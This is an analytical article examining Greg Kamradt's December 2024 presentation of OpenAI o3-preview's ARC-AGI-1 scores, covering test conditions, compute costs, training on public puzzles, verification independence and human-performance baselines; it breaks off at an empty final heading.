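# Greg Kamradt's presentation of OpenAI o3's ARC-AGI-1 results in December 2024

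## What did Kamradt announce, and how did he come to announce it?

On 20 December 2024, Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, announced on an OpenAI livestream that o3, an unreleased OpenAI model, had achieved record scores on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. It scored 75.7% with modest computing power and 87.5% with far more. People generally find the puzzles manageable, but ARC-AGI-1 was five years old and no earlier OpenAI model on its own had solved more than about a third of them.

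ARC Prize, the nonprofit that maintains the puzzles and verifies scores on them, ran o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Mark Chen, its head of research, hosted the broadcast, the last of twelve daily product announcements. Only safety researchers could apply for access to o3 that day, as Goldman reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’* (2024). ARC Prize later called the version it tested o3-preview, because the o3 that OpenAI put on sale in April 2025 was a different model.

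o3 is a reasoning model: a language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The computation it spends at that stage is test-time compute. One way to spend more is to have the model make many complete attempts at the same puzzle, known as samples, and combine them into a final answer. In its report of the same day, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the foundation gave the numbers: six samples per puzzle for the 75.7% score (low compute) and 1,024 for the 87.5% score (high compute).

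### The puzzles and what they test

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the puzzles in 2019 alongside a paper called *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task is a poor guide to intelligence, since a developer can give a machine almost any skill with enough programming or training data. He instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In *How the cofounder of Zapier recruited me*, Kamradt gave the example of Deep Blue, a program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could not play checkers or any other game. By Chollet's definition, it had high skill and low intelligence. In a later interview, MLOps Community's *Greg Kamradt* (2025), Kamradt measured efficiency by the energy and training data a system needs to learn something. A person can pick up basic Go in perhaps six hours, while the program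 that beat the best human players needed vastly more practice.

An ARC puzzle is meant to test this kind of learning on a small scale. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, usually one to four, each showing a grid before and after some transformation, and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The harder of the two puzzles that Kamradt showed on the livestream had yellow squares with coloured cells inside them. The rule was to count the coloured cells in each yellow square and draw a border to match the count. The puzzle came without instructions, so a solver had to see the yellow squares as objects, notice that the number of cells inside varied, and connect that number to the border. Grading is mechanical, because the answer grid is either right or wrong.

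Chollet gave each puzzle its own rule. If rules recurred, a system could score highly by memorizing them from the published puzzles. Because each rule is new, the system has to combine familiar concepts, such as counting, symmetry and the idea of an object, in a new way. Those concepts recur, so practice on published puzzles may still help.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell set out how the puzzles divide up in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, on her newsletter aiguide. There are 1,000 in all: 400 public ones for training, 400 public ones for evaluation, 100 private and 100 semi-private. (Some have more than one test grid, which is how 100 puzzles can yield a score of 75.7%.)

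The hidden sets exist because solutions to the public evaluation puzzles are on GitHub, and many language models have trained on data from GitHub. ARC Prize launched a leaderboard for commercial models in 2024 with *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, which compared scores on public and hidden puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 9% on the public evaluation set and 5% on the semi-private one, while the winning program from a 2020 contest scored 39% and 17%. ARC Prize acknowledged that some of the gap may be because the public puzzles are easier.

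The private set is for ARC Prize's competition, where programs run without internet access. Commercial models can't enter because they run on their owners' servers. Anyone testing one has to send the puzzles to those servers, and the owner could in principle keep them. ARC Prize therefore made the semi-private set, which it was willing to expose to that risk, and capped the cost of a leaderboard entry at $10,000. Both of o3's scores are from the semi-private set.

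### From an email to the stage

Before joining ARC Prize, Kamradt worked in data analysis and made tutorials for software developers. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, recruited him in 2024 to help run a competition that Knoop and Chollet were setting up around the puzzles, with more than $1 million in prizes. Kamradt and Bryan Landers led it together. Kamradt's job already included checking scores that other people claimed. He called himself president on the livestream, but ARC Prize (2025) did not formally announce the appointment until 8 January.

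Most of what outsiders know about the weeks before the broadcast comes from Kamradt's interview with MLOps Community. The site posted it in June 2025, but he seems to have recorded it in April, since he said o3 had been released to the public the week before. The interview is one participant's casual recollection. He guessed that OpenAI's first reasoning model dated from early or mid-2024, or possibly 2023, but OpenAI released it in September 2024.

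According to Kamradt, ARC Prize got an email in early December from an OpenAI board member the team already knew. OpenAI wanted to test a new model on ARC-AGI. The board member mentioned a very good score but gave no number. OpenAI could run the public puzzles itself, but it wanted the hidden ones to check whether the model was overfit, meaning that it had learned the quirks of the published puzzles and would do worse on new ones.

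Before the testing began, Kamradt asked two people at OpenAI what score they were claiming, and they said 87%. He wanted a figure to check against, and thought a mismatch would be a big story in itself. By his estimate, the best publicly available models then scored in the twenties, and systems built specially for ARC scored in the forties and fifties.

The testing took about two weeks and overlapped with NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference in Vancouver. Kamradt had hoped to relax and watch talks there, but he spent the conference sending puzzles to o3 through OpenAI's API. ARC Prize then wrote a one-page summary of the results and proposed a meeting to discuss them. Altman, who was on the email thread by then, replied that he was free on Tuesday at about 5:30. At the meeting, everyone read the draft on a screen and discussed it, and Altman then invited the ARC Prize team to join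 the livestream that Friday. Kamradt said the team had not considered that possibility.

Kamradt and Knoop's one condition was that OpenAI would not write their lines. They wrote the script themselves and showed it to OpenAI, which was happy with it. Two rehearsals followed, with some edits. Kamradt did not say who asked for the edits.

The dates are at least consistent. The Tuesday before the broadcast was 17 December, so two weeks of testing before that would have begun around the start of the month. The dates also imply that ARC Prize waited a few days to announce the result. On 18 December it published *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), a review of the leaderboard in which the best score was 53.6%, by a developer named Jeremy Berman. If Kamradt has the order right, the team already knew that o3 had beaten Berman's score by more than twenty points.

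### Five minutes on the livestream

Kamradt's part lasted about five minutes, from 10:05 to 10:10 San Francisco time, according to Willison's *Live blog* (2024). Coconote's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing* is an automatic transcript of the wording, but it does not identify speakers and garbles some phrases. Willison's notes match its order of events and final scores.

After going through o3's results in coding, science and mathematics, Chen introduced Kamradt as "one more surprise". Kamradt introduced the foundation and the benchmark, which he said had gone unbeaten for five years, and said that a system that beat it would be an important milestone towards general intelligence. He then showed Altman a puzzle, and Altman worked out that the rule was to place a dark blue square in the empty space. Chen was given the yellow-square puzzle, and Kamradt said he solved it faster than most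 people do. Kamradt added that a panel of people had solved that puzzle but no AI had done so yet.

Kamradt then said that ARC-AGI-1 "took 5 years to go from 0% to 5%" with leading models. ARC Prize gave the figure as four years in its report, counting from GPT-3 in 2020 to GPT-4o in 2024. Both counts leave out o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI had released just before o3, so someone who only listened to the presentation would have thought that o3 had started from 5%. According to Willison's description, the chart behind Kamradt showed the full o1 model scoring between 25% and 32%, depending on the setting, and the preview version scoring 13%.

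Kamradt first gave the low-compute score, 75.7% on the semi-private set. That run was within the leaderboard's limits and made o3 the new number one entry. He presented the high-compute run as "a capabilities demonstration" and misread its score as 85.7%. The score was corrected to 87.5% a few words later, but the transcript does not show whether he or a host caught the mistake. The chart and ARC Prize's report both give 87.5%.

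He called that score especially important because human performance was "comparable at 85% threshold", so passing it was a major milestone. The 85% was an earlier estimate of average human performance. Mitchell's aiguide post traced it to parts of the training set, not to the 100 puzzles o3 faced. Willison, typing as he watched, took Kamradt to mean that a model had beaten the top human result for the first time, which goes well beyond what Kamradt says in the transcript.

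Kamradt said the scores had made him realise that "I need to switch my worldview a little bit" and correct his intuitions about what AI can do. But he said it was still early days and the field needed more benchmarks that would last. He was excited to partner with OpenAI on the next benchmark the following year, though ARC Prize's written version of the plan listed "the OpenAI team and others" as partners.

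One of the hosts replied that OpenAI had been targeting the benchmark for a long time. A hurried qualification followed, which is garbled in the transcript but apparently meant that OpenAI had done no work specific to the benchmark. Nobody mentioned on air that o3 had trained on some of the public ARC puzzles, which ARC Prize disclosed in its report. Nobody on stage described o3 as artificial general intelligence (AGI) either. In a post that Goldman quoted, Chollet praised the result but noted that o3 still could not solve a "fair number" of simple tasks.

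### How independent was the verification?

Kamradt told viewers that ARC Prize had verified the result, which is a fair description of the scores themselves. ARC Prize held the 100 puzzles, sent them to the model and marked the answers, and the marking left no room for leniency. OpenAI was not funding ARC Prize, which wrote in January that Knoop and Chollet had provided all of its money up to then. ARC Prize's report also disclosed the training on public puzzles and the cost of the runs. ARC Prize released o3's high-compute attempts along with the prompt and asked outsiders to study the failures.

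OpenAI controlled much of the rest. ARC Prize wrote in its report that it tested at two levels of compute "at OpenAI's direction". The high-compute run cost too much to qualify for the leaderboard. Without it, the best score would have been 75.7%, still a record but well under the 85% threshold, and Kamradt could not have made the comparison with people that he called a major milestone.

OpenAI also supplied the prompt, as its researcher Brandon McKinzie said in a post that Zvi Mowshowitz included in *o3, Oh My*, on his newsletter thezvi. This probably matters little, because the prompt simply asked for the common rule that maps an input grid to an output grid. Kamradt's first thought on seeing it was "That's it?"

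A more serious limit is that o3 ran on OpenAI's machines. ARC Prize could see the system's output but not how it was produced, and Chollet could only speculate about that in the report. Other researchers could not repeat the test because they had no access to the model. The semi-private puzzles had also been through OpenAI's servers before, when ARC Prize tested GPT-4o and o1. ARC Prize did not suggest that OpenAI had kept them, and the scores are weak evidence that OpenAI had not trained on them. o3 did better on the public evaluation puzzles than on the semi-private ones, by about seven points at low compute and four at high compute. Training on the semi-private puzzles should have shrunk or reversed that gap. The evidence is weak because the public puzzles were probably easier to begin with and scores near the top have less room to differ.

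ARC Prize also stood to gain from the announcement. Kamradt announced a future partnership with OpenAI within a minute or two of announcing OpenAI's scores, on OpenAI's stage. Knoop and Chollet wrote the next month that, after the o3 testing, nearly everyone in tech had heard of their once obscure benchmark. These benefits gave ARC Prize a reason to describe the result in grand terms, but not to misreport a score, which would have ruined it as an evaluator. The two percentages therefore deserve more trust than the way ARC Prize described them.

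ARC Prize has since taken steps to be more independent of the companies it tests. When it accepted its first donations from AI labs, in November 2025, it also set up an academic panel to audit its methods (ARC Prize, 2025). Mitchell, who had doubted in her post whether o3 was really reasoning abstractly, joined the panel. ARC Prize's current published policy requires model providers to retain none of the test data, though that does not establish what OpenAI had agreed to in December 2024. It also caps any single run on the semi-private set at $10,000, which would have ruled out the run that scored 87.5%.

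## How was o3 tested, and what did each puzzle cost?

Besides the 100 semi-private puzzles, ARC Prize ran o3 at low and high compute on the 400 public evaluation puzzles, and ARC Prize's report gives results for all four runs. The cost per task is an estimate: the number of tokens o3 used on a puzzle multiplied by an assumed price per token. (A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one.)

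| Puzzles | Compute | Score | Samples per puzzle | Total tokens | Minutes per puzzle | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private (100) | Low | 75.7% | 6 | 33.5 million | 1.3 | $26 |
| Semi-private (100) | High | 87.5% | 1,024 | 5.7 billion | 13.8 | $4,560 |
| Public evaluation (400) | Low | 82.8% | 6 | 111 million | not given | $167 |
| Public evaluation (400) | High | 91.5% | 1,024 | 9.5 billion | not given | $1,900 |

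These are the costs now on ARC Prize's page. ARC Prize has changed its price assumption twice since the announcement, and the $167 figure seems to be left over from the first change.

### From grids to answers

Altman and Chen solved their puzzles on stage by looking at coloured squares, but the o3 model that ARC Prize tested took only text, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). It received each grid as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour. *Beating ARC the hard way*, a post by an OpenAI employee who did not work on o3, shows the same puzzle as a picture and as a long string of brackets and numbers. The employee doubted that most people could solve the text version. Cells that touch in the picture can be far apart in the text. For example, in a grid thirty cells wide, a cell and the one directly below it are thirty digits apart.

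This probably lowered o3's score. At high compute, o3 missed 34 of the 400 public puzzles. The researcher Mikel Bober-Irizar, writing as anokas in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, found several of these where o3 seemed to have trouble with the data format rather than the puzzle itself.

ARC Prize's report does not explain how 1,024 attempts became one answer. Mitchell, in her aiguide post, understood that o3 returned whichever answer appeared most often. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, came to the same view in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024). He noted that OpenAI's charts for o1 had included results from a majority vote over 64 samples, and that o1 pro, a more expensive version of o1, reportedly worked in a similar way. Chollet guessed that o3 searched through possible chains of reasoning while a second model judged which ones looked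 promising.

The token counts fit the simpler account, in which an ordinary reasoning model answers the same question repeatedly. At high compute, o3 used an average of 57 million tokens per puzzle across 1,024 attempts. That is about 56,000 tokens per attempt, well within the 100,000 that OpenAI allows o1 for a single response. These counts don't rule out a second model that picks among the finished attempts.

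ARC-AGI-1 allows two guesses per test grid, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), so o3's 1,024 attempts did not give it 1,024 chances to be right. A correct grid among them counted only if o3's selection method submitted it. ARC Prize did not say whether o3 used both guesses, or how it chose them.

### More attempts, but not longer ones

At high compute, o3 made many more attempts than at low compute but thought for about as long on each, on average. Kamradt, however, told the livestream audience that the higher score came from asking o3 "to think longer". The low-compute run used 33.5 million tokens over 600 attempts (100 puzzles, six samples each), or about 55,800 tokens per attempt. The high-compute run used 5.7 billion tokens over 102,400 attempts, or about 55,700 per attempt.

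Many of those attempts must have run in parallel, because the high-compute run used 170 times as many tokens but took about eleven times as long. At 13.8 minutes a puzzle, 100 puzzles take 23 hours, which fits Kamradt's recollection in his MLOps Community interview that the job ran overnight or perhaps longer.

The token counts for the public puzzles are less consistent. Going from six samples to 1,024 should have multiplied the tokens by about 171, but the reported totals differ by a factor of only 86, because tokens per sample fall from about 46,000 to 23,000. ARC Prize has not explained the drop. The high-compute total is almost exactly what 512 samples per puzzle would use at the low-compute rate, so the run may have been half the stated size, or the token count may cover only half of it. This uncertainty makes the cost figure for that run the least reliable of the four.

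A single-sample score for o3 is missing too. The leaderboard scores for GPT-4o and o1-preview came from one attempt per puzzle, as Chollet and colleagues note, while even o3's lower score used six. Some of o3's lead over those models therefore comes from the extra attempts, but probably only a small part, since a vote among six answers helps only if the model already finds the right one fairly often.

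### One token count, three prices

OpenAI had not set a price for o3 when ARC Prize tested it, so ARC Prize borrowed the prices of other OpenAI models. It has used three so far. Multiplying the semi-private token counts by each one gives these costs:

| Date of estimate | Model whose price ARC Prize borrowed | Price per million tokens | Low compute, per task | High compute, per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
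| December 2024 | o1 | $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| March 2025 | o1-pro | $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| December 2025 | o3-pro | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

OpenAI's product pages for *o1*, *o1-pro* and *o3-pro* list the same prices. These are for text that the model writes; text that it reads costs a quarter as much. Charging every token at the higher rate gives exactly ARC Prize's current semi-private totals. This overstates the cost a little if the token counts include the puzzles themselves.

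In December 2024 ARC Prize published costs only for the low-compute runs and said high-compute costs were not yet available. Willison estimated the cost of the public high-compute run at about $1.15 million by multiplying the $6,677 cost of the public low-compute run by 172, ARC Prize's figure for the difference in compute. Pricing the reported tokens at o1's rate gives about half that, $570,000, because of the mismatch described above. The same method gives $342,000 for the high-compute run on the 100 semi-private puzzles.

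In March 2025, OpenAI began selling o1-pro to developers at ten times the price of o1, as Crouse (2025) reported in *Have Some Spare Cash?*. Within days, ARC Prize switched its estimates to the new price, which it considered a reasonable proxy, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. Every estimate rose tenfold, although nobody had rerun the test or learned anything new about how much computing o3 had used. The increase led to headlines such as Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle*.

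The March figure is probably too high. If o1-pro makes several hidden attempts at a question and returns one answer, as Lambert believed, its price per token presumably covers the hidden attempts. ARC Prize's count for o3 already includes every attempt, so applying o1-pro's price would count some of the work twice. The December 2024 figure could be too low, because Lambert also suspected that o3 was built on a larger model than o1, and a larger model costs more per token. A few thousand dollars per puzzle at high compute is a more defensible estimate than $30,000, but the true price could be quite different from both.

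Some of the published figures do not fit any single price. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper introducing the benchmark's successor, gives $200 and $20,000 per task. The $200 matches o1-pro's price, but the $20,000 matches none of the three prices. The public low-compute run used 111 million tokens, which at o1-pro's $600 per million comes to about the $167 per puzzle listed, so ARC Prize seems to have missed that row when it updated the others. At o3-pro's price, the figure should be about $22.

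All of these are retail prices, or estimates of what a customer would have paid. ARC Prize measures cost this way under its testing policy. OpenAI's own spending on the runs is unknown, and the company did not respond when Sherwood News asked for comment.

ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle. At o1's price, o3 cost four times as much as a person at low compute and nearly 700 times as much at high compute. The extra attempts at high compute solved about twelve more puzzles and added $340,000 to the bill, or about $29,000 for each additional puzzle.

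### Which runs met the $10,000 limit?

ARC Prize limits spending because a high score means little if spending is unlimited. In principle, a programmer could solve ARC puzzles by listing basic grid operations and having a computer try every combination until one fits the examples. When it launched the leaderboard, ARC Prize wrote that this wouldn't be very expensive for someone with a data centre. More sophisticated methods also score higher when more money is spent on them. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, reached 43% on the semi-private set in 2024 by having GPT-4o write thousands of small programs for each puzzle. Chollet and colleagues estimated that the same approach would reach 85% with about 100 million programs per puzzle, at a cost of several million dollars for 100 puzzles. They concluded that a score now measures a method at a particular budget.

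The limit in December 2024 was $10,000 for all 500 puzzles, public and semi-private together, according to the rule Interconnects quoted. At o1's price, the two low-compute runs cost about $8,700, so o3 qualified. The high-compute run on the semi-private set cost at least 34 times the limit at any of the three prices.

At later prices, the low-compute result would have exceeded the original cost limit. At o1-pro's price, the semi-private run alone would have cost $20,100, twice the limit. At o3-pro's price, the two low-compute runs together would have cost about $11,600, slightly over the limit. The result would still pass under ARC Prize's current per-run limit at o3-pro's price, because the semi-private run would have cost $2,680.

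In spring 2025 ARC Prize took the 87.5% score off its leaderboard chart. According to a note quoted by Sherwood News, the chart showed only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, which excluded the high-compute version of o3. The note did not mention the low-compute version, although ARC Prize's own estimate at the time put that over the limit too. In April ARC Prize still described the low-compute run as having been eligible, presumably based on its price when it was tested. ARC Prize continued to describe both scores as verified.

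### What 100 puzzles can show

Another 100 equally hard puzzles would have given somewhat different scores. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of puzzles. It is 4.3 percentage points for the low-compute run and 3.3 for the high-compute run. Doubling these gives rough 95% ranges of 67–84% and 81–94%. The high-compute score of 87.5% is therefore less than one standard error above the 85% threshold Kamradt cited on stage. Mitchell thought 100 puzzles were too few for strong conclusions, and she was right about a comparison this close.

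They are enough to show that o3 was far ahead of earlier models, since the full o1 had scored 32% at best. There is also good evidence that the additional attempts helped. The score rose by 11.8 points on the semi-private puzzles and by 8.7 on the public ones. Because there were 400 public puzzles, the standard errors there are below two points, which makes chance a much less likely explanation. Kamradt also concluded in the MLOps Community interview that "you can pay for better performance."

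It is harder to say how much the extra compute improved the score. Compute rose about 170-fold on the semi-private set, or a little over two tenfold increases, and the score rose about five points for each one. If that rate held, reaching 100% would take more than 200 times the compute of the high-compute run, or close to $800,000 per puzzle at o1's price.

There is little reason to expect it to hold. Many different curves can pass through two points, and ARC Prize published no results between six samples and 1,024. Most of the gain might have come from the first fifty attempts, with almost nothing after that. The o1 results on the livestream chart, which Willison recorded, show how misleading two points can be. o1 rose from 25% to 31% between its low and medium settings, then gained only one more point at high. Those settings control how much reasoning goes into an answer, though, not how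 many attempts the model makes, so the comparison is indirect.

If o3 did choose its answers by vote, there is a more specific reason for the gains to stop. Extra attempts make the answer o3 tends to produce most often more likely to win the vote. This helps when that answer is right, but on puzzles where o3 tends towards the same wrong answer, it makes the wrong answer more likely to win. The score would then level off below 100% however much anyone spent. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now notes that reasoning systems' scores typically level off as thinking time increases, but ARC Prize never ran the larger tests that would show o3-preview's limit. In 2025, Kamradt considered that limit an open question and said that answering it would cost too much to be worthwhile.

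## Was o3 prepared for the test, and did it reach human level?

ARC Prize labelled o3 "tuned" on its chart of the December results. It noted in its report that OpenAI had trained o3 on 300 of the 400 puzzles in the public training set (75%) and had shared no further details. In a list of scores that Interconnects reprinted, Knoop used the same label for both o3 scores but for none of the earlier OpenAI models.

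On the livestream, however, one of the hosts followed Kamradt's presentation by calling ARC-AGI "a benchmark that we've been targeting" and said OpenAI had long had it in mind. The other host then tried to qualify this. In Coconote's automatic transcript, he begins "worth mentioning that we didn't", breaks off to say "we Target and we think it's an awesome Ben", and ends with "we didn't go do specif you the general". He presumably meant that OpenAI had done no specific work on the benchmark and that o3 was a general model. The transcript has no speaker labels, but Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, attributed the second remark to Altman, which would make Chen the likely source of the first.

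Altman's denial and ARC Prize's note can both be true, because "tuned" could mean two things. OpenAI might have finished training a general model and then trained it further on ARC puzzles, which is how Mitchell understood it in her aiguide post. Or it might have mixed the 300 puzzles into o3's much larger set of training data. Rhythm Garg, an OpenAI researcher whose posts thezvi reprinted, said it was the second, that the puzzles were a "tiny fraction" of the training data, and that OpenAI did no further ARC-specific training on the final version.

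Garg also said that the team wasn't thinking about ARC when it trained o3. This is harder to reconcile with the remark about targeting the benchmark, unless OpenAI had ARC in mind only as a test whose results it would report. Somebody also put 300 of the puzzles into the training data and left out the other 100, and OpenAI has not explained why.

### Did the practice matter?

Marcus, in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, accepted that OpenAI had followed the test's rules, but objected that the livestream might have led an average viewer to think o3 took the test as a person would, seeing a few examples per puzzle without practising on others beforehand. It had trained on what he believed were hundreds of public puzzles, far more practice than a person needs. He also complained that OpenAI's and Chollet's charts left out strong results from other researchers, including a group at MIT, which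 made o3's lead look larger than it was.

Mitchell had a related concern. ARC appealed to her partly because of the assumption that a solver should need little or no training on this kind of puzzle. She thought the best systems in the 2024 competition had already violated that assumption, and she wanted to know whether o3 could do as well without that training.

Chollet answered that developers are supposed to train on the public training set. In their report on the 2024 competition, Chollet and colleagues wrote that the training puzzles show solvers the format and introduce all the basic concepts used in the other puzzles. Since each hidden puzzle has its own rule, a model can't pass by memorizing old solutions. Chollet also said online that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had not generated extra ARC puzzles for training.

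Other teams had trained their models on far more puzzles. MindsAI, the top scorer in the 2024 competition, trained its model on the public evaluation puzzles and on artificial ones, then trained it again on the examples in each test puzzle, and reached 55.5% on the private set. Another group had publicly released 400,000 artificial ARC-like puzzles. These teams used much smaller models and little computing power, so their scores don't show what the same data would do for o3. But they make it unlikely that 300 practice puzzles account for most of o3's 75.7% score.

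Marcus is right that the livestream should have mentioned the training, which would have taken one sentence, and that the training weakens comparisons with people and with models that had no such practice. Chollet's argument shows that OpenAI broke no rule and that o3 could not simply have recalled the answers, but not that the practice was unimportant. Three hundred puzzles could teach a model to read rows of digits as a grid and what kinds of rules Chollet tends to invent, both of which would help with a puzzle it had never seen.

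Testing a version of o3-preview that had not trained on ARC puzzles would have shown how much that training raised its score. ARC Prize wrote in December 2024 that it had "not yet tested" such a model. It updated the costs on the same page a year later without changing that sentence, and there is no sign that anyone has run the test since. If Garg's description is accurate, such a version may never have existed, because the puzzles were mixed into the main training data. OpenAI would have had an earlier version to test if it had added the puzzles at the end, but otherwise it would have to train another model without them.

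### The o3 that went on sale

The nearest substitute came in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 to the public and said that it had not trained this version directly on ARC puzzles. ARC Prize ran it on the same 100 semi-private puzzles. It scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. (These are effort settings like o1's, not the low and high compute of the December test.)

The medium score is slightly uncertain because the model returned only 93 of 100 answers, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong. Even if all seven had been right, the score would have been about 60%, well below o3-preview's 75.7% at low compute.

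At high effort, the model answered only 37 puzzles and failed or timed out on the rest. It got 82% of those 37 right, but ARC Prize refused to treat this as a score. Earlier answers were more often correct, and the unanswered puzzles tended to be ones that weaker settings also failed. ARC Prize later got the high setting to work well enough to list it in its *Which AI reasoning model is best*, at least for the successor benchmark.

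It is tempting to read the fall from 75.7% to 53% as the value of the ARC training. But ARC Prize listed five differences between the two models, and training data is only one of them:

- The released o3 is a different model. OpenAI said it was also smaller, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*.
- The released o3 accepts images, while o3-preview took only text.
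- OpenAI does not offer customers as much test-time compute as o3-preview had.
- o3-preview trained directly on ARC puzzles and the released o3 did not, though it probably met some of them indirectly, since they are all over the internet.
- OpenAI adjusted the released o3 for chat and other products, which may have made it better at some things and worse at others.

A smaller model with less computation would probably have scored lower even with the same training data. More computation raised both models' scores. Extra samples added about twelve points for o3-preview, and moving up one effort setting added twelve for the released o3. Isolating the effect of the training data would require changing only that data, which nobody outside OpenAI could do.

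(ARC Prize's April post describes the training data as 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset". Taken literally, that would be 750 puzzles, nearly all of the public ones, including most of the evaluation set. This is almost certainly loose wording. The December note specified the public training set, and so did Garg.)

The April result is more useful as evidence of what OpenAI's methods could do without direct ARC training. The score of 53% was still a large improvement on the full o1, which had scored 32% at best, and GPT-4o, which had scored 5%. A general product had also come close to the best specialised system, the ARChitects' program, which won the 2024 competition and relied heavily on ARC training data. *ARC-AGI-2* lists that program at 56% on the same puzzles.

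### Where the 85% threshold came from

Kamradt compared o3's 87.5% with a human level of about 85%. Mitchell explained in an earlier post, *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, that the 85% figure comes from a 2021 experiment at New York University. Researchers there gave 40 puzzles from the training set to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers got 83.8% right on average. Mitchell warned that people would probably score lower on the evaluation sets, which are harder.

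When ARC Prize launched the competition in June 2024, it set 85% as the score needed to win its grand prize. It first described this as the average person's score on the public evaluation set. A reader pointed out that nobody had measured that, and ARC Prize (2024) published a correction the day after the launch. It said it had considered targets as high as 95–100% and called its choice "somewhat arbitrary". It settled on 85% partly because of existing research, and partly because a solver at that level would have more or less solved the benchmark even if a few puzzles were flawed.

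ARC Prize also promised to get this right in its future public messaging. Six months later, Kamradt's comparison on the livestream came close to the claim ARC Prize had withdrawn. Chollet was more careful in the written report, where he described o3 as "arguably approaching human-level performance" on these puzzles.

### An average person, a capable person and a group

By December 2024 there was a much better measurement of human performance. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) tested 1,729 Mechanical Turk workers on all 800 public puzzles. Most workers got five puzzles after one practice puzzle, and about ten people tried each puzzle in the evaluation set. They had three attempts at each puzzle and learned after each attempt whether it was right.

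They averaged 76.2% on the training set, so the earlier 83.8% was somewhat high even for the easier puzzles. They averaged 64.2% on the evaluation set, or 60.2% with only two attempts, as o3 had. Many people dropped out partway through, so the average could range from 52%, if they would have failed every puzzle they skipped, to 65%, if they would have solved them all.

The table uses the two-attempt figures from LeGris and colleagues.

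| Solver | Puzzles | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average online worker, 2021 | 40 training | 83.8% |
| Average online worker, 2024 | 400 training | 72.6% |
| Average online worker, 2024 | 400 public evaluation | 60.2% |
| At least one of about ten online workers, 2024 | 400 public evaluation | 97.8% |
| Two ARC Prize testers, working separately | 100 private | 97% and 98% |
| o3-preview, low and high compute | 400 public evaluation | 82.8% and 91.5% |
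| o3-preview, low and high compute | 100 semi-private | 75.7% and 87.5% |

The fairest comparison is on the 400 puzzles in the public evaluation set, because both people and o3 tried them. o3 beat the average worker by more than 20 points at low compute and more than 30 at high compute, but the conditions differed. People saw coloured pictures and got feedback between attempts, which helped them a lot. Their average on the first attempt was only 47.8%. o3 saw rows of digits, but it had practised on 300 puzzles, and solutions to the evaluation puzzles were online.

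Nobody has published a human average for the 100 semi-private puzzles. If they are about as hard for people as the public evaluation set, the average would be around 60%. Chollet and colleagues suspected that the sets differ in difficulty for people, so this estimate could be off by a fair amount, but the true average is probably still below o3's 87.5%.

An average worker is also not a very demanding standard. About a sixth of the people who tried evaluation puzzles solved none of theirs, while a third solved all of theirs. LeGris and colleagues cautioned that their averages reflect the performance of internet workers paid at a given rate, and could change with better incentives or a different group of people.

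*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) repeats the two ARC Prize testers' scores of 97% and 98% on the private set, which give an idea of how a capable person does. ARC Prize has not said who the testers were or how it chose them, but they probably weren't typical. o3 scored 87.5%, about ten points below them, a gap of roughly three standard errors. By early 2026 models had narrowed the gap but not closed it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) gives 93.0%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, as the best well-documented semi-private score.

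A score near 100% can also mean that at least one person in a group solved nearly every puzzle, which is a much easier standard to meet. If ten people each have an independent 30% chance of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. Such a score is good evidence that people can solve the puzzles, which is what ARC Prize mainly wants to establish, but no single person achieved it. o3 did not get credit for a puzzle just because one of its samples was correct.

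ARC Prize has made these meanings easy to confuse by labelling both 98% for ARC-AGI-1 and 100% for ARC-AGI-2 as the score of a "human panel" on its leaderboard. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that the 98% was one person's score, while the 100% meant that at least two people had solved each puzzle. It estimates that the average person tested on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private puzzles got 53% or less. ARC Prize has since tested people more thoroughly, with 458 participants for ARC-AGI-3, according to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

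A model can match a person's score without solving puzzles as a person does. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) criticises the common practice of treating accuracy as a measure of underlying ability. o3's results had already given some reason for this concern, since ARC Prize described the public puzzles it missed at high compute as straightforward for people.

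Calling o3's 87.5% "human level" is accurate if that means doing better than the average online worker, but not if it means matching a capable person who is trying. The 85% threshold doesn't correspond to either standard. o3 had very likely passed the average worker already with its low-compute score of 75.7%, which Kamradt announced first, and the far more expensive run still scored below ARC Prize's own testers.

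## Was o3 the step change that ARC Prize described?

In ARC Prize's December 2024 report, Chollet called o3's result a "step-function increase in AI capabilities", meaning a sudden jump. He was claiming both that scores on ARC-AGI-1 had shot up and that o3 could adapt to unfamiliar tasks in a way that earlier language models could not. Kamradt conveyed the first point on stage with his "0% to 5%" history. Chollet also wrote that o3 was not AGI, and that passing ARC-AGI-1 would not make any system generally intelligent.

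### How large was the jump?

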